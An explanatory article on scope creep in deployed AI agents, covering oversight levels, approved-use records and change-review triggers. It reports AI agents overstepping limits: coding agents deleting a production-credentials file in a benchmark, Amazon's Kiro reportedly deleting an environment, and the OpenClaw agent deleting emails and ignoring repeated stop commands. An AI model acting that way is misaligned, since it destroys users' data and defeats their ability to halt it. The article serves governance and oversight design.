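# Scope creep in deployed AI agents: when oversight designed for low-risk work is reused for riskier work

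## What an oversight model is, and what scope creep means

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and uses tools to carry out a task. A chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, while an agent with the right access can look up the order, decide that the customer qualifies and send the money. Organisations that deploy agents usually keep some human check on them and fit the check to the job. For example, a person might review a few finished cases if mistakes would do little harm, or approve each action in advance if they could do serious harm. Scope creep occurs when an organisation extends an agent's use beyond what it assessed without making a new oversight decision, so the original check stays in place.

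### What an agent can do, and how much it decides

Much of the useful vocabulary comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that writes guidance for organisations that deploy agents. In version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (May 2026), IMDA acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent, then lists the parts that agents tend to share: a language model, instructions, memory, some ability to plan, and tools, which let the model search a database, send a message or make a payment. The surrounding system includes controls, such as access limits and human approvals, and logs of what the agent did.

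An agent's action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Giving write access to an agent that could only read an order database enlarges its action-space, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without a person's approval. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its judgement, and an agent that needs approval for every step has even less.

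Action-space and autonomy can change independently. In IMDA's example, one version of a software-engineering agent has a lot of autonomy but little action-space, because it can search and read any file on its own but cannot write to any. Another version can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University to which IMDA refers, treats autonomy as a design choice for the same reason. Developers can hold an agent's capabilities and environment fixed and still decide how much it does alone. The reverse is also possible and matters more for scope creep, because a company can leave the autonomy setting alone for a year and believe that nothing has changed, even though it has given the agent a much larger action-space.

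In an invented example, an online marketplace runs a customer-support agent. At stage 1, the agent answers order-status questions using the order database, and a supervisor reads a sample of finished conversations every week. At stage 2, it also issues refunds of up to €500. At stage 3, it changes the bank details the marketplace uses to pay its sellers. The supervisor still reads a sample every week. Each step looks small to the support team because the chat window, the queue and the agent's name stay the same.

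### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA sorts human involvement into four levels, which correspond to four of the five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (operator, collaborator, approver and observer). IMDA has no level for the fifth role, consultant. The first two columns below follow IMDA's descriptions, and the other two are inferred from them.

| Level | When a person must approve | What the person can prevent | What the person only discovers |
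|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | Any wrong action the reviewer recognises | Wrong actions the reviewer let through |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment | Errors at those steps, plus anything the person notices in time to pause the agent or take over | Errors in the smaller steps between |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying above a set amount | Errors at the critical steps | Everything below the threshold |
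| Agent operates, human observes | Never | At best, repeats of an error that someone has already found | Every first error, if an audit picks it up |

An approval gate is a point at which the agent cannot proceed until a person approves, so that person can stop a mistake before it happens. Where no gate exists, organisations tend to rely on a sample audit, which checks a fraction of actions after they are completed. The auditor can correct the case, repair the instructions and spare the next customer, but the audit comes too late to stop the first seller's payout from going to a stranger.

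The third level's threshold can split an agent's work between levels. If the marketplace required approval only for refunds above some amount, every refund below that amount would run at the fourth level, whatever the policy document called it. One agent can therefore operate at several levels at once, and a single label for the whole agent hides this.

Gates also prevent fewer errors than their position suggests, since a reviewer has to notice an error to stop it. IMDA worries about automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed reliably, and advises organisations to track the override rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent is nearly always right. The catch rate, the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop, can distinguish between the two,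 but to measure it someone must already know which actions were wrong.

### The parts of an oversight model, and what each assumes

An oversight model is the arrangement by which people approve, watch, audit, stop and correct an agent. A usable description covers not only how involved people are, but also who checks, what they see and when, how fast they can stop the agent, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

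In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a working definition of human oversight that came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, in Germany. They define it as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system "for a specific task". It requires people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The reference to a specific task matters because scope creep changes the task. Oversight is sufficient or insufficient for a particular task, so each of its parts carries assumptions about that task.

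Assigning someone to check an agent's work assumes that they can recognise a mistake. A support supervisor can spot a wrong answer about a parcel, but to judge a refund she needs to know the returns policy and how people abuse it. To judge a change of bank details, she needs a way to verify that the person asking is the seller.

The supervisor can catch an error only if what she sees contains evidence of it. At stage 1, the conversation and the order record show whether the answer was right. At stage 3, a patient, well-prepared impostor's transcript reads much like a genuine seller's, so she could read all of it and still not know which one she was dealing with. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) say that oversight of a running agent requires an independent basis for judgment, as well as a boundary on the agent's authority, a checkpoint placed according to risk, and the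 power to stop the agent. They warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation people use to justify the action, as happens when a supervisor works from the agent's own summaries.

Oversight models also differ in timing. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and change it to prevent future harm. The marketplace's weekly sample is systemic oversight. It relies on nothing irreparable happening within a week, which is a reasonable assumption for delivery dates. But for actions that move money, Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after the payment "records consent too late".

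Reading also achieves little if the reader cannot act on it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) uses the term causal power for the ability to intervene in ways that influence a system's processes and outputs. The supervisor can intervene only slowly, by reporting a bad reply so that an engineer can adjust the instructions. That works when each error annoys one customer, but an agent that has misread a refund rule can issue wrong refunds all night. IMDA says more generally that agents take decisions so quickly that it is hard for oversight mechanisms to detect and prevent unauthorised actions before they cause harm.

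Oversight models often depend on reversibility. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise-automation company, sorted the internal IT tickets that its own agent handles. About 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status inquiries, go through with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. The justification is that every action in this tier is reversible, so errors leave no lasting damage. That seems right for a status inquiry. But if a password reset lets in an intruder, Dayos can reset the password again but can't undo what the intruder read in the meantime. An oversight model that relies on reversibility therefore needs the damage to be reversible, not just the action.

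Whether an agent has earned lighter supervision also depends on the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate document from IMDA's, recommends matching human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of an action, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. But an agent demonstrates reliability on particular work. After a year of correct answers about parcels, the marketplace still knows very little about how the agent will handle a forged bank letter.

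An organisation that wants to preserve these assumptions has to write them down. An oversight assignment is the recorded decision to give an agent, workflow or action a particular oversight model and a named responsible person. The approved-use record states what the organisation approved the agent to do and the assumptions behind its oversight. A reopening trigger is a change, defined in advance, that requires a new oversight decision.

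Some evidence suggests that this information is scarce, at least in public. Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 engineering, documentation, security and governance sources about agents. Of these 63 sources, 40 clearly showed how the agent reached its tools, and 37 showed how its actions were recorded. Six clearly showed where checkpoints were placed, four showed whether whoever validates the result is independent, and two showed the means of recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources for their detail rather than at random, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so the counts cannot show how many deployments lack a working checkpoint. They do suggest that someone who inherits an agent with only this kind of documentation will learn what it can do long before they learn who could have stopped it.

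### Scope creep and overreach

Overreach is when an agent takes unrequested or unauthorised action during a task. Suppose the marketplace agent changes a seller's bank details. If its job is to answer order-status questions, it has overreached. If the head of support added bank changes to its duties on Monday and nobody reconsidered the weekly sample, the agent has done its job, but the marketplace has allowed scope creep. The log entry could be identical in both cases. Better instructions and tighter permissions help against overreach but do little to prevent scope creep, because the organisation itself rewrites the instructions and grants the permissions.

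*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures overreach directly, using 500 scenarios in which a user gives a coding agent a harmless request, and about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six language models. It counts a run as overeager if the agent does something outside its authorisation that either changes files or other state, or reads a location on a predefined sensitive list. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a five-file directory. Two files are rubbish. Another looks stale but holds the only copy of the production credentials, and three of the four products deleted it.

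The most widely quoted result comes from a smaller experiment, in which Qu and colleagues ran 76 paired scenarios with and without a block of text stating what the user had authorised. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the GLM-4.6 model, removing the statement raised the share of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied in wording, clutter and other features, the effect mostly disappeared. For Claude Code on GLM-4.6, the gap between prompts with no stated boundary and prompts with an explicit one was 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues say the small set gives an upper bound on the effect. The small set's results were also unstable, with one rate at 21.1% under one random seed and 6.6% under another. A written statement of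 scope probably helps, but the 17.1% figure is too unreliable to plan around.

The choice of product made a bigger difference. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products on the same models. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The products differ in more than their approval gates, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The rates, which cover models available by May 2026, may also be a little high, since human annotators confirmed only 19 of 25 flagged runs in a check sample. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the other products, which suggests that it didn't overreach less just because it did less.

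A newer benchmark, *ScopeBench* (2026), runs each task once with no restrictions and once with prohibitions, such as a ban on creating new accounts. In its pilot, violations did not differ significantly between prohibitions given in a casual message and the same prohibitions given in a formal brief. Polishing the wording of a scope statement may therefore do little to prevent violations.

Some of the literature uses "scope creep" to mean overreach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, classifies the work of Qu and colleagues as scope-creep measurement. In security guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, instead applies the term to excess permissions, such as a calendar bot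 that can see everyone's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies come close to the organisational problem when they recommend mechanisms to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", but the word "autonomously" excludes cases where a manager deliberately moves the agent to riskier work.

Excess permissions make scope creep easier. Had the marketplace given its agent write access to seller accounts at stage 1, perhaps because one login covered everything, stage 3 would have needed no access request, and nobody in IT would have had a reason to ask what had changed. A remembered approval, meaning a permission that someone grants once and the system then applies to later actions without asking again, has much the same effect. The Australian Signals Directorate treats such stale permissions as a way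 in for attackers when systems check entitlements only at start-up, but they can also allow scope creep with no attacker involved.

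## Recording what was approved and which changes reopen the approval

Suppose an auditor visits the marketplace at stage 3. She can see from the logs that the agent changes sellers' bank details, and from the access settings that it has permission to do so. She also finds that a supervisor reads a sample of conversations every week. But she can't tell whether anyone decided that a weekly sample was enough for bank details, or whether it is left over from when the agent answered questions about parcels. If she asks the support team, they will probably describe the agent as it works now. She can't reconstruct the history from the access settings either, because each new setting overwrites the last.

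Whoever checks whether an agent's use has expanded needs an approved-use record, which describes the agent as it was on the day it was approved. *Scope Creep & Deployment Beyond Intended Use*, an entry in an online handbook of AI risks, explains that expansion is otherwise invisible "because there is no baseline to compare against". The handbook's incidents are illustrations, not documented cases, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The record can fit on one page, and the people who run the agent should be able to find it.

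### The fields of the record

The purpose should be narrow enough for a newcomer to decide whether a proposed use falls inside it. "Customer service" is too broad because it also covers refunds and changes to bank details. The handbook recommends describing the specific task, then listing rejected uses and the reasons for rejecting them. The Singaporean bank OCBC, one of IMDA's case studies, set such limits for agents that draft memos on the source of private-banking clients' wealth. The agents extract, draft and check, but they don't make credit, onboarding or risk decisions, and they run only when a predefined workflow starts them.

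Exclusions matter because new tasks tend to be proposed alongside familiar ones. The handbook includes a short program that compares a proposal with the record by looking for matching phrases. If the record permits "answer order-status questions", the program will classify a proposal to "answer order-status questions and change seller bank details" as apparently in scope, provided the proposal also mentions a permitted type of data. It will reject the proposal only if the record excludes bank changes in the same words the proposal uses. The handbook offers the program as a first check before a proper review, but a busy manager can easily make the same mistake.

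The approval record needs separate entries for users and for the people affected. At stage 3, someone in the chat asks for new bank details, but the seller whose money goes to the wrong account may never have spoken to the agent. A new audience can also change the risk, even when the task sounds harmless. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, had 26 agents working across the company when it built its first one for outsiders. That agent answers questions about the company and its agents. Because strangers could try to compromise it, the company gave it a separate, curated dataset and had employees vet incoming messages before the agent saw them.

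The entry for tools and permissions should list each tool and whether the agent can write through it or only read. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a law firm's guide for organisations deploying agents, recommends that the permissions in a contract match the system's operational configuration. The record should match it too, so whoever fills it in should copy the permissions from the live system instead of the design document. If the agent holds a permission that its task doesn't need, the record should list it as surplus, with a date for removing it. The entry for data should list the sources the agent can read, the data it must not receive and anything it remembers between sessions.

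Monetary limits need a total as well as a cap per action, since a €500 cap on each refund doesn't limit how much an agent can refund in a night. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, sets such a total for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. IMDA reports that before each cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent can access, the limits on expense claims and the maximum for the whole bank transfer. The system blocks anything outside those terms. The approval record should also include the volume of work, even when no money moves. A supervisor who reads 100 of 2,000 conversations sees 5% of them, but if the agent's workload grows to 10,000, reading 100 covers only 1%.

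The model entry should give the exact version of the model, because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product name. It should also give the version of the instructions. Another entry lists the systems that rely on the agent's output. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one invented stock figure leads later steps to order too much or too little. An agent that only reports stock can therefore cause purchases if somebody connects a purchasing system to its reports, even though the agent's own settings have not changed.

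The oversight entry needs a separate line for each group of actions that gets a different check. The owner is a named person responsible for the whole arrangement.

An expiry date forces a decision even if nobody has noticed a change. IMDA recommends that authorisations generally last for a set time or session. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, a user's approval for file edits lapses at the end of the session. But approval for shell commands, which can do far more damage, is permanent for that project or command, though the system can ask again if a later command looks suspicious. An organisation that permits such approvals should at least list them in the record.

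Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), will soon expect banks and insurers to record some of these fields. It wants them to have an inventory of their AI uses in place from October 2027, with details such as approved modes of use, training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026).

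### Turning Singapore's risk factors into entries

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood, and lists five factors for each. Access to external systems appears under both, because an agent can disrupt an outside system or leak data to it, and someone can use outside content to attack the agent. The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction.

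The list has no scores or weights. Ratings of low, medium and high, which organisations will be tempted to add, are hard to compare over time. If one person rated the agent "low" in January and another rated it "medium" in June, the agent may have changed or the raters may disagree. The facts behind the ratings are easier to compare, and the last column below suggests which ones to record.

| Factor | What raises the risk, according to IMDA | Entry to compare later |
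|---|---|---|
| Impact: domain and use case | Little tolerance for error; many or critical business processes depend on the agent | The task, the exclusions and the processes it supports |
| Impact: sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with memory that persists between sessions | Data sources, forbidden data and what the agent retains |
| Impact: external systems | The agent can leak data to outside systems or overload them | Each outside system and what the agent sends to it |
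| Impact: scope of actions | Write access; a wide range of actions, such as control of a whole computer | Each tool, marked read or write |
| Impact: reversibility | Changes that are hard to undo, for instance because they create a contract | For each write action, who can undo it and how long that takes |
| Likelihood: autonomy | The agent uses its own judgement instead of following a procedure | Steps that need approval and the longest run without a person |
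| Likelihood: task complexity | Many steps, or difficult analysis at each step | The usual steps and the policies the agent must interpret |
| Likelihood: outside exposure | Contact with systems or content that outsiders control | Everyone who can put text in front of the agent |
| Likelihood: third-party operation | An outside supplier provides or runs the agent, with limited visibility | The supplier, and what it can change without asking |
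| Likelihood: system complexity | Several agents that interact, feedback loops, or a combination of other factors | Every agent or system that exchanges work with this one |

### The assumption behind each control

The record also needs to include why someone thought each control was enough, which is easy to leave out. In its November 2025 draft, MAS proposed an inventory whose fields included purpose, scope, data, dependencies, a risk rating, validation status and roles, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. The handbook's record template is longer and includes exclusions and triggers. Neither has a field for why the chosen oversight suits the use, so a later reader would learn that someone had rated the system low-risk but not what would make that rating wrong.

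Dayos is more explicit, justifying its biweekly audit of password resets and similar tickets on the grounds that they are reversible. If "biweekly" means every two weeks, this assumes that Dayos can reverse an error up to two weeks after it happens, without lasting damage. Writing the assumption down in this form makes it possible to check. When a manager proposes adding a new kind of ticket to the tier, the engineer can ask whether a mistake on that ticket would still be harmless after two weeks.

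An approval can also depend on assumptions about how people will behave. EY's *Six steps to enhance governance and increase agentic AI’s value* describes a low-to-medium-risk agent that reviews vendor contracts and suggests wording. Its scope of responsibility includes the statement that "there is always human review of the agent's output". The light oversight of this agent depends on that review always happening. If a contracts team starts sending the agent's wording straight to vendors on busy days, the agent will be doing the same work with much less protection.

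One way to find an assumption is to finish the sentence "this check is enough because...". The answer should be specific enough that a reviewer can tell if it stops being true, such as "a wrong delivery date costs the buyer no money and support can correct it the same day". "The risk is low" is too vague to be shown false. This method will miss assumptions that nobody thought of, so when an incident surprises everyone, the assumption it exposed should be added to the record.

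For stage 1 of the marketplace agent, the completed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry at approval |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer signed-in buyers' questions, in web chat, about the status and delivery date of their own orders |
| Exclusions | Refunds, cancellations, complaints and account changes, because a weekly sample would find a wrong payment too late |
| Users and people affected | Buyers only |
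| Tools and permissions | Order database, read only; chat replies. No surplus permissions |
| Data | Order contents and parcel status. No payment or bank details. The agent retains nothing after a chat closes |
| Limits | No power to move money; up to 4,000 conversations a week (now about 2,000) |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version; instructions version 1.0; the supplier gives notice before changing the model |
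| Systems that rely on the output | None |
| Oversight | The support supervisor reads 100 finished conversations a week beside the order records and can have an engineer switch the agent off within four hours |
| Assumptions | A wrong answer costs the buyer no money; a second message corrects it; the chat and order record together reveal it; a week's delay does no lasting harm |
| Owner | Head of support |
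| Approval and expiry | 12 January; expires 12 July |

With this page, the auditor can quickly answer her question. At stage 3 the agent writes to seller accounts, handles bank details and affects people outside the original group, and the payout system acts on what the agent enters. The assumptions behind the approval also no longer hold. The supervisor still reads 100 conversations a week, and there is no later record of why that should be enough.

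### Sorting changes into three classes

The auditor finds the problem only after it has happened. To catch it earlier, the marketplace has to decide in advance which changes will reopen the approval. IMDA added advice on this in version 1.5, on the grounds that small modifications can have large effects as an agentic system grows more complex. It names four kinds of trigger for a change review:

- technical triggers, such as a model update or a modified tool
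- environmental triggers, such as a shift in domain or business context
- performance triggers, such as anomalous behaviour or worsening results
- regulatory triggers, when compliance requirements change

It then matches the level of review to the risk of the change. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may follow a lighter process. Material changes, such as model updates and autonomy adjustments, may require a full governance review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

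The examples sort changes partly by which component was edited, which can mislead. If the marketplace's agent already has a login that can issue refunds, moving it from stage 1 to stage 2 takes only one more sentence in its instructions, and an engineer could in good faith file that as a prompt refinement. It is safer to classify a change by its effect on the record, whichever component was edited.

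The US government's FedRAMP programme, which certifies cloud services for federal agencies, is a working precedent. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), providers send no formal notice of routine recurring changes. They report "adaptive" changes, such as larger than normal feature improvements, within ten business days after finishing them. They give at least 30 business days' notice before starting "transformative" changes, which alter the service's risk profile or what customers must do. Moving to a different certification class requires a new assessment.

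Three classes of change are enough for an organisation with its own agents. For a log-only change, the owner goes ahead and records what changed and why. For a quick reassessment, someone outside the requesting team reads the assumptions in the record before the change goes live and decides whether each still holds. If one fails, the change needs a full new decision, which means a fresh risk assessment, a new choice of oversight and a new record. The agent keeps its old scope until that decision is made. The table applies these classes to common changes. Its assignments are a proposal based on the precedents here, not an official list.

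| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording in the instructions, same tasks | Log only | No entry in the record changes except the instructions version |
| A routine fix to a tool, same permissions | Log only | The agent can do nothing new |
| More users of the same kind, within the volume limit | Log only | The approval already allowed for them |
| A larger sample or an extra approval gate | Log only | The check becomes stricter |
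| A smaller sample or fewer gates | Quick reassessment | The old assumptions may not support a weaker check |
| A new model version | Quick reassessment, with repeat tests | Past reliability belongs to the old model |
| Longer runs without a person | Quick reassessment | Errors can build up before anyone can stop the agent |
| A rise in complaints or strange behaviour | Quick reassessment | An assumption may have failed although nobody changed anything |
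| A monetary limit up to 25% above the approved figure | Quick reassessment | The same kind of loss, somewhat larger |
| A larger rise, or a first power to move money | Full new decision | The possible loss is outside what anyone assessed |
| Read access becomes write access | Full new decision | An error can now alter something |
| A new affected group | Full new decision | Evidence from the old group may not carry over |
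| A new type of sensitive data | Full new decision | A leak would now do a different kind of harm |
| Another system starts to act on the output | Full new decision | A wrong answer becomes a wrong action with no person in between |

The 25% threshold is an illustration, and an organisation should choose its own from the loss it can bear.

Model updates are harder to classify than the table suggests. IMDA gives them as an example of a material change that may need a full governance review. FedRAMP treats adding a model to an approved AI service as an adaptive change, provided it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. That condition covers where the data goes, but an organisation that lets an agent act also has to consider what a new model will do with the same tools. Repeating the original tests is a reasonable middle course for a low-stakes agent. A full approval decision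 is safer if the agent moves money or the tests reveal new behaviour.

The team that wants a change has an incentive to put it in the lowest class. FedRAMP requires providers to keep auditable records of how they evaluated each change, and to explain the chosen category and name the approver in their notices. The marketplace can record the same information in one line of its log, so that a later reviewer can challenge the reasoning.

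### When triggers slow the work, and when people split changes

Managers may object that all this will stop useful work. Requiring too many approvals can indeed slow work, and it can also weaken oversight, as bank regulators have found. The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps set the rules for the statistical models banks use to estimate credit risk. Those rules also have three classes of change: those that need a supervisor's permission, those that need advance notice and those a bank reports afterwards. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) concludes that the number of changes needing permission had strained supervisors and, together with the approval process, caused "undue delays". Banks' requests had also left supervisors with less capacity to investigate weaknesses on their own initiative.

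A heavy approval process also encourages people to avoid it. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes the old requirement to ask permission for changes as one of the largest historical incentives for building separate government versions of cloud services. FedRAMP now lets providers notify the government instead. An office team facing a slow approval form may similarly run its own unregistered agent.

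These precedents involve outside authorities supervising whole industries, so an internal reviewer should be able to answer faster. They still support keeping the top class of changes small. Under the EBA's draft rules, only fundamental changes, such as redeveloping a model, automatically need permission, and most others are judged by their measured effect. A bank must give advance notice if it makes its validation tests more lenient, but can report stricter tests afterwards. Extending a model to additional types of loan still needs permission unless the bank can prove that the model is representative of them. New loans of a type the model already rates don't count as an extension.

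Urgent work needs a separate approval process. FedRAMP lets providers make even transformative changes during an emergency, as long as they complete the notices and assessment afterwards. The handbook proposes temporary approvals for urgent business needs, with closer monitoring and an expiry date that nobody can extend without a formal renewal. Without such an expiry date, the marketplace could let its agent issue refunds for the Christmas rush and leave that permission in place months after the rush ended.

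A different problem with thresholds is that people can stay below them by moving in small steps. Suppose the marketplace has properly approved refunds of up to €500 and then raises the limit by 20% four times, to €600, €720, €864 and about €1,037. If the reviewer compares each rise with the previous limit, every step is under 25% and gets a quick reassessment, although the limit has more than doubled. If the reviewer compares with the original €500 instead, the second rise brings the total increase to 44% and requires a full new decision. A team that makes modest requests every quarter will produce the same result without intending to evade review.

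The EBA requires banks to treat a group of modifications to one rating system as a single change, particularly if they are similar in nature, and to measure their combined effect. This stops banks from staying under the threshold by splitting a change and testing each piece separately. The rule works well for repeated changes to a figure such as a refund limit, but changes to an agent are often of different kinds. The marketplace might let the stage 1 agent remember earlier chats, then open the chat to people who haven't signed in, then leave it running over weekends with no engineer on call. Each change seems modest, but together they would let an anonymous user plant text on Friday night that the agent carries into other conversations until Monday.

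For that reason, each reassessment should compare the whole agent, including the proposed change, with the whole original record. The reviewer notes every difference since the approval, field by field, and asks whether the assumptions still hold with all of them in place, so she doesn't need to decide which changes belong together. Only a full new decision should replace the baseline. If every quick reassessment reset it, the marketplace would again be comparing each step only with the last. The comparison also depends on an accurate log, which is one reason to periodically check the live agent against the record.

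Cumulative comparison need not be a disadvantage for expansions that are gradual by design. The EBA lets a bank assess the parts of a change separately if the rollout takes more than a year and the bank has notified its supervisor of the plan. IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced its coding agents in phases. GovTech began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and barred the agents from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so. During that phase, it built central logging and tested the controls for the next one, which extends the agents to other agencies and later to contractors. The marketplace could have planned its three stages the same way, making a separate record and choice of oversight before each one began.

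## How an agent's use expands without a new decision

GovTech could review its coding agents phase by phase because it had planned the phases. Unplanned expansion is harder to catch because often nobody requests it. A supplier releases a better model, or a busy team starts sending the agent's drafts without reading them. The work becomes riskier, but the person who keeps the approved-use record receives no request.

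Shi and DiFranzo call part of this problem autonomy creep, in which delegated scope expands "through defaults, remembered permission, or reduced prompts". It is one of eight risk modes that they offer as categories for inspecting a system, not as estimates of how often problems occur.

That definition covers what an agent may do without asking. An agent's use can also expand without any change to its permissions, for example when it starts working on real data or when another system starts acting on its output. The table covers both kinds of expansion. The signs are inferred from how each route works, so an organisation should test them on its own logs before relying on them.

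| Route | Sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Added tools or permissions | The agent can do something that the approved-use record doesn't list | Live access settings; every tool the agent called in the past month |
| Real data replaces test data | Real names, addresses or account numbers appear in the agent's inputs | Connection settings; a few recent inputs |
| People send drafts unread | Drafts go out seconds after someone opens them | Times of opening and sending; edit history |
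| Other systems rely on the output | New programs or teams read what the agent writes | Access logs of the databases and folders it writes to |
| Higher limits or volume | Amounts, totals or weekly counts exceed the recorded figures | Transaction records; approvals per reviewer per hour |
| Remembered approvals, fewer prompts | Sensitive actions have no matching approval | The approval log beside the action log; stored "always allow" rules |
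| A more capable model or longer tasks | Runs have more steps, or last longer without human input, than when the organisation chose its monitoring | Model version; steps and hours per run |

Most of these checks need logs that distinguish the agent's actions from people's, and many organisations lack them. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The survey found that 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and that 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. The company sells products for this problem, so its figures deserve some caution. But an organisation can check its own logs in a few minutes by looking up an action the agent certainly took and seeing whose name is on it. If the name is an employee's, the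 other signs will be hard to interpret until the agent has its own identity.

### Added permissions and borrowed ones

A new tool or permission normally shows up in an agent's access settings, because someone has to grant it. Comparing those settings with the approved-use record will reveal it even if the agent has never used it. The comparison can fail if the agent works through an employee's login, because what the agent can do then depends on who is running it. Its access can grow when a senior engineer starts using it or when a current user is promoted, even though the agent's own settings stay the same.

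An AI agent's use of its operator's permissions seems to have contributed to an incident at Amazon in December 2025. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), the Financial Times reported employees' claims that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro opted to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

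Amazon disputed much of this in a public statement. It confirmed that Cost Explorer, which cloud customers use to track their spending, was interrupted in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions. It attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual changes. It also denied that a second event had affected its cloud business. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

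Amazon has a point about the cause, since a person with the same role could presumably have deleted the same environment. But Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. The newspaper had described this kind of check as missing. The case therefore confirms that access was wider than Amazon thought it had given, which is one element of scope creep. Neither account establishes that Amazon first approved Kiro for low-risk work and later extended its use, so the case doesn't confirm the whole sequence.

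### A test inbox replaced by a real one

An agent can move from test data to real data without any change to its task, tools or instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described doing this with an agent called OpenClaw. For weeks she had tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. She then directed it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but do nothing until she said so, and it started deleting emails.

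A screenshot that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she ordered it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, including a loop meant to run until nothing old was left. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini.

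Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that it deleted Yue's entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The commands in the screenshot excluded recent emails and those on the keep list, so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

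Yue blamed context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, which can omit details. Yue believes her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that compaction removed her instruction to wait.

Her explanation is plausible but unproven. According to Gizmodo, the agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it. That isn't strong evidence against her, because a language model can write this after a user complains even if the instruction was no longer in its context window during the deletions. A bigger problem is that compaction would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue sent new messages telling the agent to stop.

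Her oversight consisted of an instruction to ask first and the ability to interrupt. It relied on several assumptions that the toy inbox either satisfied or never tested:

- The instruction would still be in the context window when the agent needed it. The toy inbox was apparently small enough for this to hold.
- A message from her phone would stop the agent. While the agent behaved well, she had little occasion to find out.
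- A mistake would cost little, as is usually true of a test inbox.
- Weeks of good results would carry over to the real inbox. If compaction was the cause, more weeks of testing wouldn't have helped, because the toy inbox was too small to trigger the fault.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the workflow had worked on the toy inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. A company running a successful pilot could make the same mistake. Read-only mailbox access would have been safer while the agent was making suggestions, because the mail system would have blocked the deletions even if the model had lost its instructions.

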